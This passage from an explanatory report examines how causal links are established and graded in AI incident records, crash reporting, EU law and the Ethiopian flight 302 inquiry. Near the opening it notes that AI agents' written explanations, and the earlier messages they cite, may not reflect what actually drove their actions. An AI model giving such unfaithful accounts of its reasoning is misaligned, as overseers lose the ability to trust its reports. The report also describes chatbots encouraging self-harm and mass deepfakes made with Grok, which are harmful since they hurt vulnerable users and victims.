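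HANSARD stores an agent's account of its own reasoning but gives it no causal arrows. Suppose the search agent writes, "I used this price because the organiser confirmed it." The graph records that the agent wrote this sentence, but it does not add an arrow from the organiser's confirmation to the price, because models' explanations often don't match what their behaviour depended on. If the organiser sent an email, the recording software will have logged it separately, and investigators can remove it in a replay to see whether the agent chooses a different price.

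METR gave more weight to agents' written reasoning when it studied the agents at Hugging Face, but it was asking why they acted and could compare their reasoning with what they did next. The HANSARD rule concerns what may enter a causal graph as established. Investigators who apply it too literally can miss that written reasoning can itself influence later events, for instance when another agent reads it and follows the plan. The text is then an input like any other, and the graph needs an arrow from it to the agent that read it, whether or not the explanation was true.

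Audita, by contrast, requires each message to cite the earlier messages that its author acted on, and treats these citations as causal links. Du and Chen call a citation an admission. That seems reasonable for a program that follows fixed rules, but a language model could cite a message that had no effect on it, or leave out one that did. Replay should catch many of the false citations, since removing an irrelevant message would not change the outcome. It is less likely to reveal a missing citation, because Audita looks for causes only among messages that the citations connect to the harm. HANSARD does not rely on the agents for these connections, but it is still a design, and Sardianos and colleagues report no experiments testing it.

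## Incident databases and reporting rules: what gets recorded as a causal link

Most people who record AI incidents work from news articles or forms that companies fill in. Unlike an engineer who can replay a failed run, they cannot test a causal claim before recording it, but they still have to decide whether AI had enough to do with a harm to justify an entry. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. The definitions in use require quite different links between a system and a harm.

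### What gets an event on the record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a non-profit public archive that had collected more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, mostly from journalism. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm "where an AI system is implicated". A system is implicated if it played an important role in the chain of events, even if other causes mattered more. Editors apply a loose but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened "in substantially the same way" without the system.

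Editors could apply this wording differently in cases of pre-emption. One editor could treat deletion by the script as a different way of losing the customer table and record the agent, while another could decide that the loss would have been substantially the same and leave the agent out. Separately, the AWS outage might not qualify because editors normally exclude service outages without serious documented consequences.

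The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically finds AI incidents in the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm, such as injury or damage to property. It defines a hazard as an event in which an AI system could plausibly lead to such a harm.

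Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has a narrower rule, which it has applied to more than 200 AIID incidents. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) says there must be "a direct link" between the system's behaviour and the harm. Hoffmann seems to use "direct" to mean that an analyst can trace the chain from the system to the harm. A person can still come between the two, since one of her six mechanisms of harm is the failure of human oversight.

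The US road-safety agency NHTSA doesn't require a causal link for a crash to be reportable. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, in effect since June 2025, requires certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes on public roads that meet set criteria, such as a death or a trip to hospital. The order covers automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises. A crash qualifies only if the automation was in use "at the time of or immediately (≤ 30 seconds) before the crash".

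Suppose a lorry runs into the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light, and a passenger goes to hospital. The operator has to report the crash, even though the lorry would have hit a human-driven car in the same spot. Requiring reports regardless of cause helps the regulator, because a causal condition would let each company judge which of its own crashes counted. The 30-second window also covers crashes in which the automation hands back control just before impact.

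NHTSA says its crash report data may reveal common patterns or systematic problems, "any of which may reflect a potential safety defect". It sorts crashes by which of two types of automation companies say was running, but warns that companies have sometimes confused the two. It also cautions that its totals are not adjusted for how many vehicles a company operates or how far they drive.

| Record | Link required | Who decides, and from what |
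|---|---|---|
| AIID | The harm probably would not have happened in substantially the same way without the AI | Editors, from published sources |
| OECD monitor | The AI led to the harm, directly or indirectly | Language models, from news articles |
| CSET | A direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm | Annotators, from AIID reports |
| NHTSA | Automation in use at the crash or up to 30 seconds before it | Manufacturers and operators, from what they learn of the crash |

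The robotaxi at the red light would appear in NHTSA's data but should fail the AIID's test. The Tempe crash would have met all four rules if they had existed in 2018. Adding up entries from several of these sources would mix claims of involvement with claims of dependence.

### One mistranslation, from news report to statistic

In October 2017 a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software translated the phrase as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him by mistake. The AIID recorded this as incident 72 under the title "Facebook translates 'good morning' into 'attack them', leading to arrest".

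The causal claim in the title probably passes the but-for test, since police would be very unlikely to arrest a man for posting "good morning". But the arrest presumably also depended on the police acting before an Arabic speaker had checked the original post, and the title mentions only Facebook's part.

Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, use this incident to show how an annotator can infer technical causes from news coverage. Their taxonomy covers a system's goal, the methods behind it and the causes of its failure. The goal, translation, was obvious from the articles. The annotator then looked up earlier incidents with the same goal, including gender bias in Google Translate and an app that had translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur. According to one article, Facebook had recently moved to neural networks, and according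 to another, Arabic's many dialects make it hard to translate. The annotator combined this material with general knowledge of translation software and inferred two causes, "distributional bias" and "limited training data".

Both causes are plausible, but nobody had examined Facebook's model. The annotator inferred them from how translation systems usually fail. Annotators also consult the labels on earlier incidents, so a wrong guess about one translation failure can influence the next, and after a few rounds the repeated guess looks like a pattern.

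Pittaras and McGregor mark every label as either "known", meaning nearly certain, or "potential", meaning more likely than average to be relevant. Annotators also link each label to the passages that support it and explain their reasoning, so that others can check it. In the first 41 incidents, 48.68 per cent of the labels were marked known and the rest potential.

Those figures probably overstate how well the causes are established, because they also cover goals and methods. The average incident had 7.41 labels (1.20 for goals, 2.43 for methods and 3.78 for causes), of which about 3.61 were known. Pittaras and McGregor say that goals are nearly always known. If every goal label was known, about 2.41 of the other 6.21 labels were known, or 39 per cent. The share for causes alone could be even lower, since methods are usually easier to identify than causes.

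Researchers then turn the entries into statistics. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined the AIID, the OECD monitor and a third database into a set of 9,001 incidents since the start of 2016, a period that includes the arrest. They describe the databases as recording incidents in which AI systems "directly or indirectly caused harm". The AIID, however, records alleged harms, and Atherton and McGregor warn that an incident's title is not a finding of technical causation.

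Allmendinger and colleagues compared the incidents with companies' filings to US financial regulators and found that half of the 1,901 incidents they could match belonged to a type of risk the company had never disclosed. The change of wording matters little for this main result, because a few entries that were wrong about AI's role would hardly affect the comparison. But anyone who quotes 9,001 as the number of harms AI has caused is relying on thousands of causal judgements, most of them based on news coverage alone.

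### Language models that read the reports

About two thirds of the 9,001 incidents came from the OECD monitor, where language models make the causal judgement. A news service groups articles about the same event, and about 1,000 groups a day mention AI. A small model, GPT-4o mini, discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the majority label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event is labelled a hazard even if its summary described an incident. The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate.

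Whether the monitor records that AI "led to" a harm depends on how most journalists described it in the first few days. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to end up under a separate event. The NTSB took about 20 months to publish its findings on the Tempe crash. If the same crash happened today, the monitor would classify it long before anyone had reconstructed what the software did in the last six seconds before impact.

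MIT publishes a tracker in which a language model reads the AIID's reports and assigns what the tracker calls causal categories. These cover whether a person or an AI was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after the system's release. The model tagged about half of all incidents as intentional and only 2 per cent as occurring before release. These categories usefully describe the circumstances, but they don't establish that the harm depended on the AI. In a fraud that used a deepfake video, "intentional" correctly describes the fraudster's aim, but the victim might also have fallen for an ordinary phone call. MIT also lists causes for individual incidents, which it more accurately labels "possible causes identified by the model".

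MIT says that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it gives no figures and refers to a forthcoming article. This is reassuring only if the experts agree well. Air traffic analysts in the HFACS study agreed poorly even with their own earlier codes, and a model that matched them would not be much use. CSET found that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between its annotators but could not remove it.

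Allmendinger and colleagues report that agreement between Claude Opus 5.5 and a human coder on 100 incidents was 0.92 out of 1, after correcting for chance. A second Claude model independently labelled a tenth of the incidents. Agreement between the two models was 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk and 0.66 to 0.84 on which organisation had deployed the system. These are good results, though two models from one developer may share mistakes. The scores also measure agreement about what the articles contain, and the articles may be wrong.

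### What editors may never find out

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty is unavoidable. Outsiders can't get some facts, such as how a company had configured its model, and nobody can recover facts that the logs never recorded or that were lost when someone destroyed the logs. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect gaps in the record even where the law requires companies to report.

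They put causation among the facts that may be unattainable, since it depends on what would have happened without the system. That seems right for most of the incidents they handle but too pessimistic as a general rule. Ablations and replays can give good evidence about a counterfactual, and checking a script's credentials can sometimes settle it, but an editor working from five news articles can't do any of these things.

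The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that even stating the causal question can be hard. Tax officials, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused families of fraud, and many children ended up in foster care. Paeth and colleagues write that it is unclear when officials began using the algorithm. Without that date, an editor cannot tell which accusations were made too early to have depended on it. Long-running incidents can also involve several versions of a system, each with its own faults.

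Paeth and colleagues do not think any of this should stop people from recording incidents, and point out that aviation and computer security manage with similar gaps. They recommend labeling facts as known or potential, partly because editors can upgrade or downgrade a label as evidence arrives. The AIID's core record has no such labels and relies on words like "reportedly" and "allegedly", which are easy to lose when somebody turns the entries into a spreadsheet.

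### Why counts do not measure effects

Even if every entry in a database were correct, the number of entries would not show how much harm AI causes or whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a count depends on how often people report incidents, how widely they use the systems (exposure), and how often a given amount of use leads to harm.

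A search of the AI Incident Database for chatbots and self-harm in the United States found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, which looks like a sixfold increase. But some entries described one death, while others summarised thousands of conversations. The estimated number of conversations behind the entries rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, and two summary entries accounted for nearly all of the rise.

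Mengesha and colleagues built separate estimates by extending OpenAI's figures to other chatbots and combining them with usage data. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published data on how well its models responded.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
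| Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | About half as high |

On these estimates, the number of bad responses rose while the risk in each conversation fell. The estimates are rough, since companion apps popular with teenagers may behave quite differently from ChatGPT. After allowing for some of the uncertainty, the researchers gave this combination of trends a weight of only 58.6 per cent. But the estimates are still better here than the count of entries, which could not show that each conversation might have become safer.

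The falling share measures bad responses, not the chatbots' effect on self-harm. Some people who received a bad response would have come to no harm, and others would have harmed themselves without using a chatbot. Estimating the effect would require a comparison group of similar people who did not use chatbots, or who used a safer one. Good responses may also have prevented some deaths, but incident databases do not record prevented deaths.

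Hoffmann notes that reliance on journalism also distorts the AIID, which contains too many attention-grabbing incidents and too few duller ones. If reporters lose interest in a kind of failure, its count can fall while the failures continue. For this reason Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to treat counts as safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of the bias in coverage.

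Crash reports depend less on what journalists choose to cover, because reporting is compulsory, but they also omit exposure, such as the number of miles driven. Suppose company A reports 60 crashes with its automation in use and company B reports 24. If A's cars drove 20 million miles and B's drove 4 million, A has 3 crashes per million miles and B has 6. To find out whether either company's automation makes driving more dangerous, one also needs the crash rate for human drivers on the same roads, at the same times and in the same weather. If that rate is 2 per million miles, the relative risk (RR), the rate with the automation divided by the rate without it, is 1.5 for A and 3 for B.

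### From a rate to a single crash

A passenger hurt in one of A's cars would like to know whether the automation caused that crash. Even a perfect comparison gives only a range, as the replays did for the conference agents' failure. Over 10 million miles, A's cars have 30 crashes and human drivers would have had 20, so at least 10 of the 30, or one third, depended on the automation. For B, the figures are 60 and 20, so at least two thirds did. In general, the probability that a crash with the automation in use depended on the automation is at least

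(RR − 1) / RR

The formula holds only if there is no confounding, meaning that the two groups don't differ in anything else that affects crashes. If A runs its cars mainly at night in busy districts and the human drivers are mostly commuters, the comparison partly measures the difference in driving conditions.

The formula gives a minimum because automation can prevent some crashes while causing others. Suppose A's software prevented 8 of the 20 crashes that human drivers would have had. Then 12 of its 30 crashes would have happened anyway, and the other 18, or 60 per cent, depended on the automation. The relative risk is still 1.5. In the extreme case, the software prevents all 20 and causes 30 new ones, so every crash depends on it. A relative risk of 1.5 is therefore compatible with any probability from 33 to 100 per cent that a given crash depended on the automation.

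Some American courts have treated a doubling of risk as the point at which causation becomes more likely than not, because the formula gives a probability of one half when the relative risk (RR) is 2. A doubling is enough for that conclusion if the comparison is sound. A smaller increase doesn't prove the opposite, because the true probability may be well above the minimum the formula gives.

If automation lowers the crash rate, the formula gives a negative number and the minimum is zero, though a particular crash can still depend on the automation. The formula describes a crash picked at random from B's record, so an investigator who has the logs of a particular crash should use them. For example, if one of B's crashes was the lorry hitting a stationary robotaxi, hardly anyone would put the probability for that crash at two thirds.

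### What European law requires

Regulators can't wait for that kind of certainty, so they have to decide how much evidence of causation should trigger a duty. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. The first criterion discards any incident in which AI was not a causal factor. In two of their ten test cases, psychological harm from chatbots and non-consensual deepfakes made in bulk with Grok, they could not answer the but-for question for a single interaction. These cases qualified for escalation only after they grouped many interactions together.

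Their conclusion is more convincing for the chatbots than for the deepfakes. A person's distress may build up over hundreds of conversations, so any single one might not make a difference. But a fake image that Grok made would not exist without Grok, unless the user had turned to another image generator. It is hard to establish how much of the victim's distress is due to one image among thousands.

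The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including death, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link to the system or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident is widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

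The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 says that indirect causal links count. If an AI system misreads a medical scan and a doctor relies on the result and harms a patient, the provider has to report it, even though the doctor made the decision. Article 73 also prohibits a provider from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before telling the authorities. If such a rule had covered Grok, xAI would have had to notify the authorities before making changes that could obscure what had gone wrong.

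A provider that reports under Article 73 may have only a reasonable suspicion of a causal link. This low threshold makes sense because some unnecessary paperwork is better than a missed warning that could lead to deaths, but the authorities should expect some reports to describe coincidences. Gomez and colleagues think the Act's reporting threshold is too high in one respect, because it generally requires harm to have occurred. For example, a developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon but never learn whether that person went on to harm anyone.

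Article 73 has little practical effect so far. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for others to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. Even then, researchers may not learn much, because the reports go to national authorities and, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

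Article 55 of the Act already applies to the largest general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Since August 2025, it has required developers of models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. Developers that sign it agree to provide a root-cause analysis, which must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed.

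This requires much more than a suspicion. A developer in xAI's position would have to describe the prompt, the posts in the thread and the failure of whatever should have blocked the replies. But the code doesn't require the developer to test each factor by removing it, so the AI Office may still be unable to judge whether the named factors made a difference.

Compensation has its own rules. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, so no claim can rely on it yet. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Because this can be very hard with complicated software, the directive lets courts presume some of these points:

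- If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes whichever of them the claimant could not prove.

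The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose an AI assistant with a known file-deleting fault is running on a home computer, and all the family photographs disappear. Lost files are typical of such a fault, so the court presumes that the fault caused the loss. In fact, the computer's disk had failed an hour earlier and destroyed the photographs first. If the company can prove this, it owes nothing. If the owner has thrown the disk away and no log survives, the company will probably have to pay for a loss that its product did not cause.

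That result can still be fair, because somebody has to bear the loss when the evidence is inconclusive, and the company was better able to keep logs and fix the fault. But the presumption adds no information about what happened on the disk. AIID editors may drop words like "allegedly" once a court has formally found a violation. In a case like this, they would need to check whether the court had found that the assistant deleted the photographs or had only presumed it.

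## Ethiopian Airlines flight 302: labelling competing explanations

Readers cannot tell a proven cause from a presumed one when both are recorded in a field headed "cause". Investigators in several industries therefore grade their causal claims with words such as "probable" and "possible". The crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 is useful for comparing these grades because three official bodies studied the same flight recordings and disagreed about the causes.

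Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 and crashed about six minutes later, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) led the inquiry. The NTSB took part because Boeing is an American company, and the French bureau, the BEA, took part because Ethiopia had asked it to read the damaged recorders. Both asked for changes to the draft report that the EAIB did not make. Each published its objections separately after the final report came out on 23 December 2022.

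### What all three accept

An angle-of-attack sensor uses a small vane that turns in the airflow to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had one on each side of its nose. According to the timeline in EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the two readings began to differ just after lift-off. The right reading stayed near 15 degrees, while the left rose to 35.7 degrees and then reached 74.5 within three quarters of a second.

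Several systems used the false reading. The captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning, and his airspeed and altitude displays became wrong. Once the flaps were up and the autopilot had disconnected, the reading also activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack seems too high, this software pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. Lower numbers on the stabiliser's scale mean more nose-down.

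| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS moves the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units over nine seconds; the captain pulls back with about 90 pounds of force |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up electrically for two seconds, to 2.3 units |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS acts again; the captain trims against it for nine seconds |
| About 05:40:38 | The crew switch off the stabiliser's electric motor |
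| 05:40:43 | A third nose-down command; the stabiliser does not move |
| By 05:43:11 | The crew have switched the motor back on |
| 05:43:21 | A fourth command moves the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1 |
| 05:43:44 | The recordings end, with the nose more than 40 degrees down |

AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian finding of probable cause, which begins with repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS "due to erroneous AOA [angle of attack] input". In its press release on the report, BEA (2023) accepted the conclusions about MCAS, and the NTSB also accepts that false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The bodies disagree about why the sensor failed and how much the pilots' actions contributed.

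### Why the sensor failed

According to FlightGlobal, the Ethiopian investigators concluded that the sensor failed "most likely" because of a "power quality problem", probably an intermittent wiring fault dating from production. The flight recorder showed that the left sensor's heater lost power at the time of the malfunction. Pilots had also reported erratic altitude and vertical-speed readings 18 days after delivery, and the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, had shut itself down three days before the crash. The investigators add that a bird strike cannot explain these earlier problems.

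That is true, but nobody had claimed it could. The earlier faults, one of which was a dead power outlet for the captain's computer, make an electrical explanation somewhat more plausible. How much more depends on whether the faulty equipment shared wiring or a power supply with the left sensor.

The NTSB argues that a foreign object, most likely a bird, struck the vane and broke it off at the hub. Collins Aerospace, which made the sensor, had tested and modelled the ways it could fail. By the NTSB's account, the recorded readings did not match any internal failure but matched earlier cases in which birds had broken vanes. At the aircraft's speed of about 170 knots, a half-pound bird would have been enough to break the vane, and eagles are common around the airport. The comments in BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* are firmer, describing an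 impact as "the only possible scenario" and a bird as the most likely object.

The heater's loss of power seems to favour the electrical explanation, but it does little to distinguish between the two explanations because both account for it. In the Ethiopian account, the power problem made the sensor fail, while in the American account, the heater's circuit broke when the vane did.

The Ethiopian investigators replied that a runway inspection had found no bird remains or pieces of vane. The NTSB answered that the inspection took place eight days after the crash, covered about a quarter of the runway and missed the area where the false readings began. The inspection would probably have missed any debris, so its finding none is very weak evidence that there was none. Nobody recovered the sensor at the crash site either, according to the news report *U.S. safety experts dispute Ethiopia 737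 MAX crash findings*.

The impact explanation is better supported, because it accounts for both the sudden jump in the reading and its later behaviour. The argument still has a gap as FlightGlobal reports it, because the NTSB's statement rules out faults inside the sensor, whereas the Ethiopian investigators blamed the power supplied to it and maintain that many kinds of power problem can produce a false output. A published test that fed disturbed power to the same type of sensor would answer them directly.

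The NTSB and the BEA both favour an impact, but both rely on the Collins analysis, so the BEA's agreement is mostly a second reading of the same tests and adds little independent evidence. Collins had an interest in the result, since a bird strike would clear its product of fault. On the other side, the Ethiopian state owns the airline, and a bird strike would raise questions about wildlife control at the airport, which the NTSB complained the inquiry had missed the chance to address.

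MCAS acted on the reading of a single sensor, so either fault could have triggered it, and the case for redesigning MCAS is the same under both explanations. Other repairs depend on which fault occurred. If a production fault in the wiring was responsible, other aircraft may have it too.

### How far the crew's actions contributed

The BEA objects that every cause and contributing factor in the Ethiopian report concerns MCAS. It wanted the report to add these contributing factors:

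- The crew did not apply the stall procedure or the checklist for unreliable airspeed before MCAS first acted.
- The captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, contrary to the stall procedure.
- He used too little electric trim to counter MCAS.
- He did not reduce thrust when the speed became excessive, which helped make the forces on the column and the manual trim wheel unmanageable.
- The airline sent out information about MCAS only through an electronic system, Logipad, which could not show whether pilots had understood it.

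The NTSB went further in its comments on the draft, saying that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures that existed at the time, even with MCAS pushing the nose down. This is a but-for claim about the crash itself. The BEA's statement that the crew's actions "played a role in the chain of events" is looser, and could be true even if better flying would only have delayed the crash.

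Ethiopia's transport minister said in April 2019 that the crew followed the manufacturer's procedures. The timeline partly supports her. The first officer proposed switching off the stabiliser motor 35 seconds after MCAS first acted, and the captain agreed. Boeing and the US aviation regulator had told pilots to take this step after a similar crash in Indonesia in October 2018. But by then the stabiliser was far out of position, and the first officer reported that manual trim was not working.

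The false reading also helps explain why the crew did not reduce thrust. It left the automatic throttle in the wrong mode without setting off an explicit alert, so the engines would stay at take-off thrust until somebody noticed. The crew should have noticed, but they were dealing with a shaking control column, several warnings and two different airspeed readings. A causal graph would therefore need an arrow from the sensor to the failure to reduce thrust, as well as one from that failure to the crash.

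The dispute over information is similar. The Ethiopian investigators criticised the lack of MCAS documentation for crews. The NTSB called this criticism misleading because Boeing had given every operator of the aircraft the information four months before the crash. Both could be right if the information reached the airline without the pilots understanding it, a possibility raised by the BEA's point about Logipad.

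To establish that the crash depended on the crew's actions, investigators need evidence of what would have happened if the crew had acted differently. In a Boeing simulator, crews felt it was instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed to relieve the force on the column. That makes the captain's two-second input look unusual, but crews in a simulator may expect trouble and know that they will survive it. Of the BEA's factors, the lack of trim has the clearest link to the crash, since fully reversing the first MCAS input would have removed most of the load on the column. The missed checklists have a less direct link because, even if the crew had completed them, MCAS could have acted once the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

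The crash could have depended on both MCAS and the crew, so they are not rival causes. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the inquiry concluded that pilot performance had played an even greater role. As with the AWS outage, there is no obvious way to measure which of two necessary factors mattered more. The better complaint is that the Ethiopian report left a question unexamined. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, a safety expert named Lauber said investigators should have looked harder at why the crew "failed to take meaningful action". The first officer had 361 hours of flying experience, and the BEA regrets that the published transcript leaves out passages showing his difficulties.

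### How established schemes grade a causal claim

The two disputes need different kinds of grading. It is uncertain whether a wiring fault or an impact occurred, but either would readily explain a failed sensor. The recorders leave much less doubt about what the pilots did, but it is uncertain whether their actions changed the outcome. A word such as "probable" can refer to doubt about whether an event occurred or doubt about its effect.

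The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) tests first whether a factor existed and then whether it had an influence. It calls a factor contributing if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened, the consequences would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. Walker and Bills (2008), in *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations*, define "probably" as a likelihood above 66 per cent, following the scale that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses. The bureau can report a factor that does not meet this definition as one that increased risk.

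This is a stricter test than the one in Annex 13, where any reduction in probability is enough. But the third part of the Australian definition lets analysts build chains. Suppose poor training probably led to a missed checklist, which probably led to excessive speed, which probably led to the crash, and that each link has a 70 per cent chance of being real. If the links are independent, the chance that all three are real is

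0.7³ ≈ 0.34

or about one in three. Every link passes the threshold, and the training counts as a contributing factor, although the crash probably did not depend on it through this chain.

Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch expresses its confidence in words rather than numbers. If its investigators name a causal factor without qualification, they are satisfied both that it was present and that it was directly relevant to the accident. If they are less certain of either, they add "probable" or "possible", and where there are several explanations they may call one more likely than another. The wording is easy to read, but readers can't tell from "a possible causal factor" alone whether the branch doubts that the factor was present or that it was relevant.

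Doctors grade suspected reactions to drugs with categories that the World Health Organization (WHO) developed with its collaborating centre in Uppsala, Sweden.

| Category | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no other disease or drug can explain the reaction; it eases plausibly after the patient stops the drug; it is a recognised and specific kind of reaction; if necessary, it returns when the patient restarts the drug |
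| Probable | Reasonable timing; other explanations are unlikely; it eases after the patient stops the drug; no restart is required |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another disease or drug could also explain it |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | Assessors need more data or are still examining it |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

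Stopping and restarting the drug are interventions on one patient, which makes this scheme unusual among ways of grading single cases. Neither is conclusive, because a rash might have faded anyway, and a patient who expects the nausea to return may feel sick from the expectation alone. Doctors also can't ethically restart a drug that nearly killed someone, so the strongest evidence is often missing for the most serious reactions. Investigators of AI incidents have fewer such limits, since they can restore a suspect prompt in a test copy without exposing users to it.

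The last two categories, "possible" and "unassessable", are also useful because they separate cases where someone has judged the evidence from cases where nobody can. An incident database that offers only "possible" will mix these cases.

### Four labels for a causal link

Incident records can use a simpler set of epistemic labels, which describe what kind of support a causal link has.

| Label | Meaning | Example from flight 302 |
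|---|---|---|
| Observed | Records of the incident itself show the link | The fourth MCAS command moved the stabiliser |
| Modelled | A calculation, a simulation or a test on a substitute supports the link | An impact broke the vane and produced the false reading |
| Hypothesised | The link fits the evidence, but no test that could have contradicted it supports it | A wiring fault produced the false reading |
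| Refuted | The result of a named test contradicts the exact claim | The third MCAS command moved the stabiliser |

The labels record what anyone did to check an explanation, and they do not rank the explanations. A careful simulation can be better evidence than a brief observation of two events in a log, and a hypothesis may turn out to be right. The "known" and "potential" marks that some database editors use are different because they record how sure an annotator is.

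The label "observed" needs the most care because it can mean either that someone saw one event follow another or that someone saw the outcome change when somebody intervened. Only the second is a test of dependence. The recordings show that the readings diverged at 05:38:44 and that a warning light for the sensor's heating came on a few seconds later. That sequence is consistent with both explanations of the failure.

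The stabiliser is a better case because the crew switched its motor off and later back on. With the motor off, MCAS's third command did not move the stabiliser, and the aircraft climbed from about 1,500 to 6,200 feet above the airfield while the pilots pulled hard on their controls. When they restored the motor, the next command moved the stabiliser and the aircraft dived. This resembles stopping and restarting a drug to see whether a symptom goes away and returns. It is strong evidence about what moved the stabiliser but weaker evidence about what caused the dive, because the aircraft was flying faster by then and the pilots were probably tiring.

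Even here, some of what looks like observation is inference. The EAIB explains that the flight recorder had no channel for MCAS or for the position of the motor's switches. Investigators recognised MCAS from a pattern: the autopilot was off, the flaps were up, and the flight computer commanded the nose down. They inferred that the motor was off partly because the stabiliser did not respond to a command. On that evidence alone, it would be circular to cite the motionless stabiliser as evidence of what switching off the motor does. But the voice recorder provides independent evidence, because the first officer called out the cut-out just before the third command. A record should therefore read "observed in sequence" or "observed under intervention", and should name the instrument that supplied the evidence.

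The label "refuted" is easily applied to more than the evidence rules out. The runway inspection refuted the claim that searchers would find debris on that part of the runway eight days later, but it did not refute a bird strike. If the Collins tests were sound, they refuted the claim that one of the internal faults they covered had produced the recorded readings. Shortening this to "sensor fault: refuted" would also appear to rule out the wiring as a cause. Similarly, if a developer removes a line from a chatbot's prompt and the fault persists, an editor should mark as refuted only the claim that the fault could not occur without that line.

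*Concept-Grounded Attention* (Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades, 2026) describes a related scheme that marks relationships in a knowledge graph as validated, hypothesised, promoted or invalidated. The status depends on how the relationship was confirmed and whether the sources were independent, not on a model's confidence. Under such a rule, the NTSB and the BEA would not count as two independent confirmations of an impact, because both relied on Collins.

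### A record for each explanation

A label is more useful when it comes with the reasons for it. The record below has ten fields, filled in for the two explanations of the sensor failure.

| Field | Electrical fault | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | An intermittent wiring fault disturbed the left sensor's power and made it give a false reading | An object broke the left vane at the hub and made the sensor give a false reading |
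| Type of link | Actual cause: the false reading depended on the fault | Actual cause: the false reading depended on the impact |
| Label | Hypothesised | Modelled |
| Evidence for | Earlier electrical faults; loss of heater power, which an impact also explains | Wind-tunnel tests and modelling match the sudden jump and later readings; earlier bird strikes produced similar data |
| Evidence against | The readings match a broken vane and no known internal fault | Nobody found the vane or a bird, though the search was late and partial |
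| Rival claims | Impact; a flaw in the vane's hub | Electrical fault; a flaw in the vane's hub |
| What would change the label | To modelled: disturbed power reproduces the readings in a test. To refuted: somebody finds the missing vane near the runway with signs of an impact | To observed: the same find near the runway. To refuted: somebody identifies the left vane in the crash crater |
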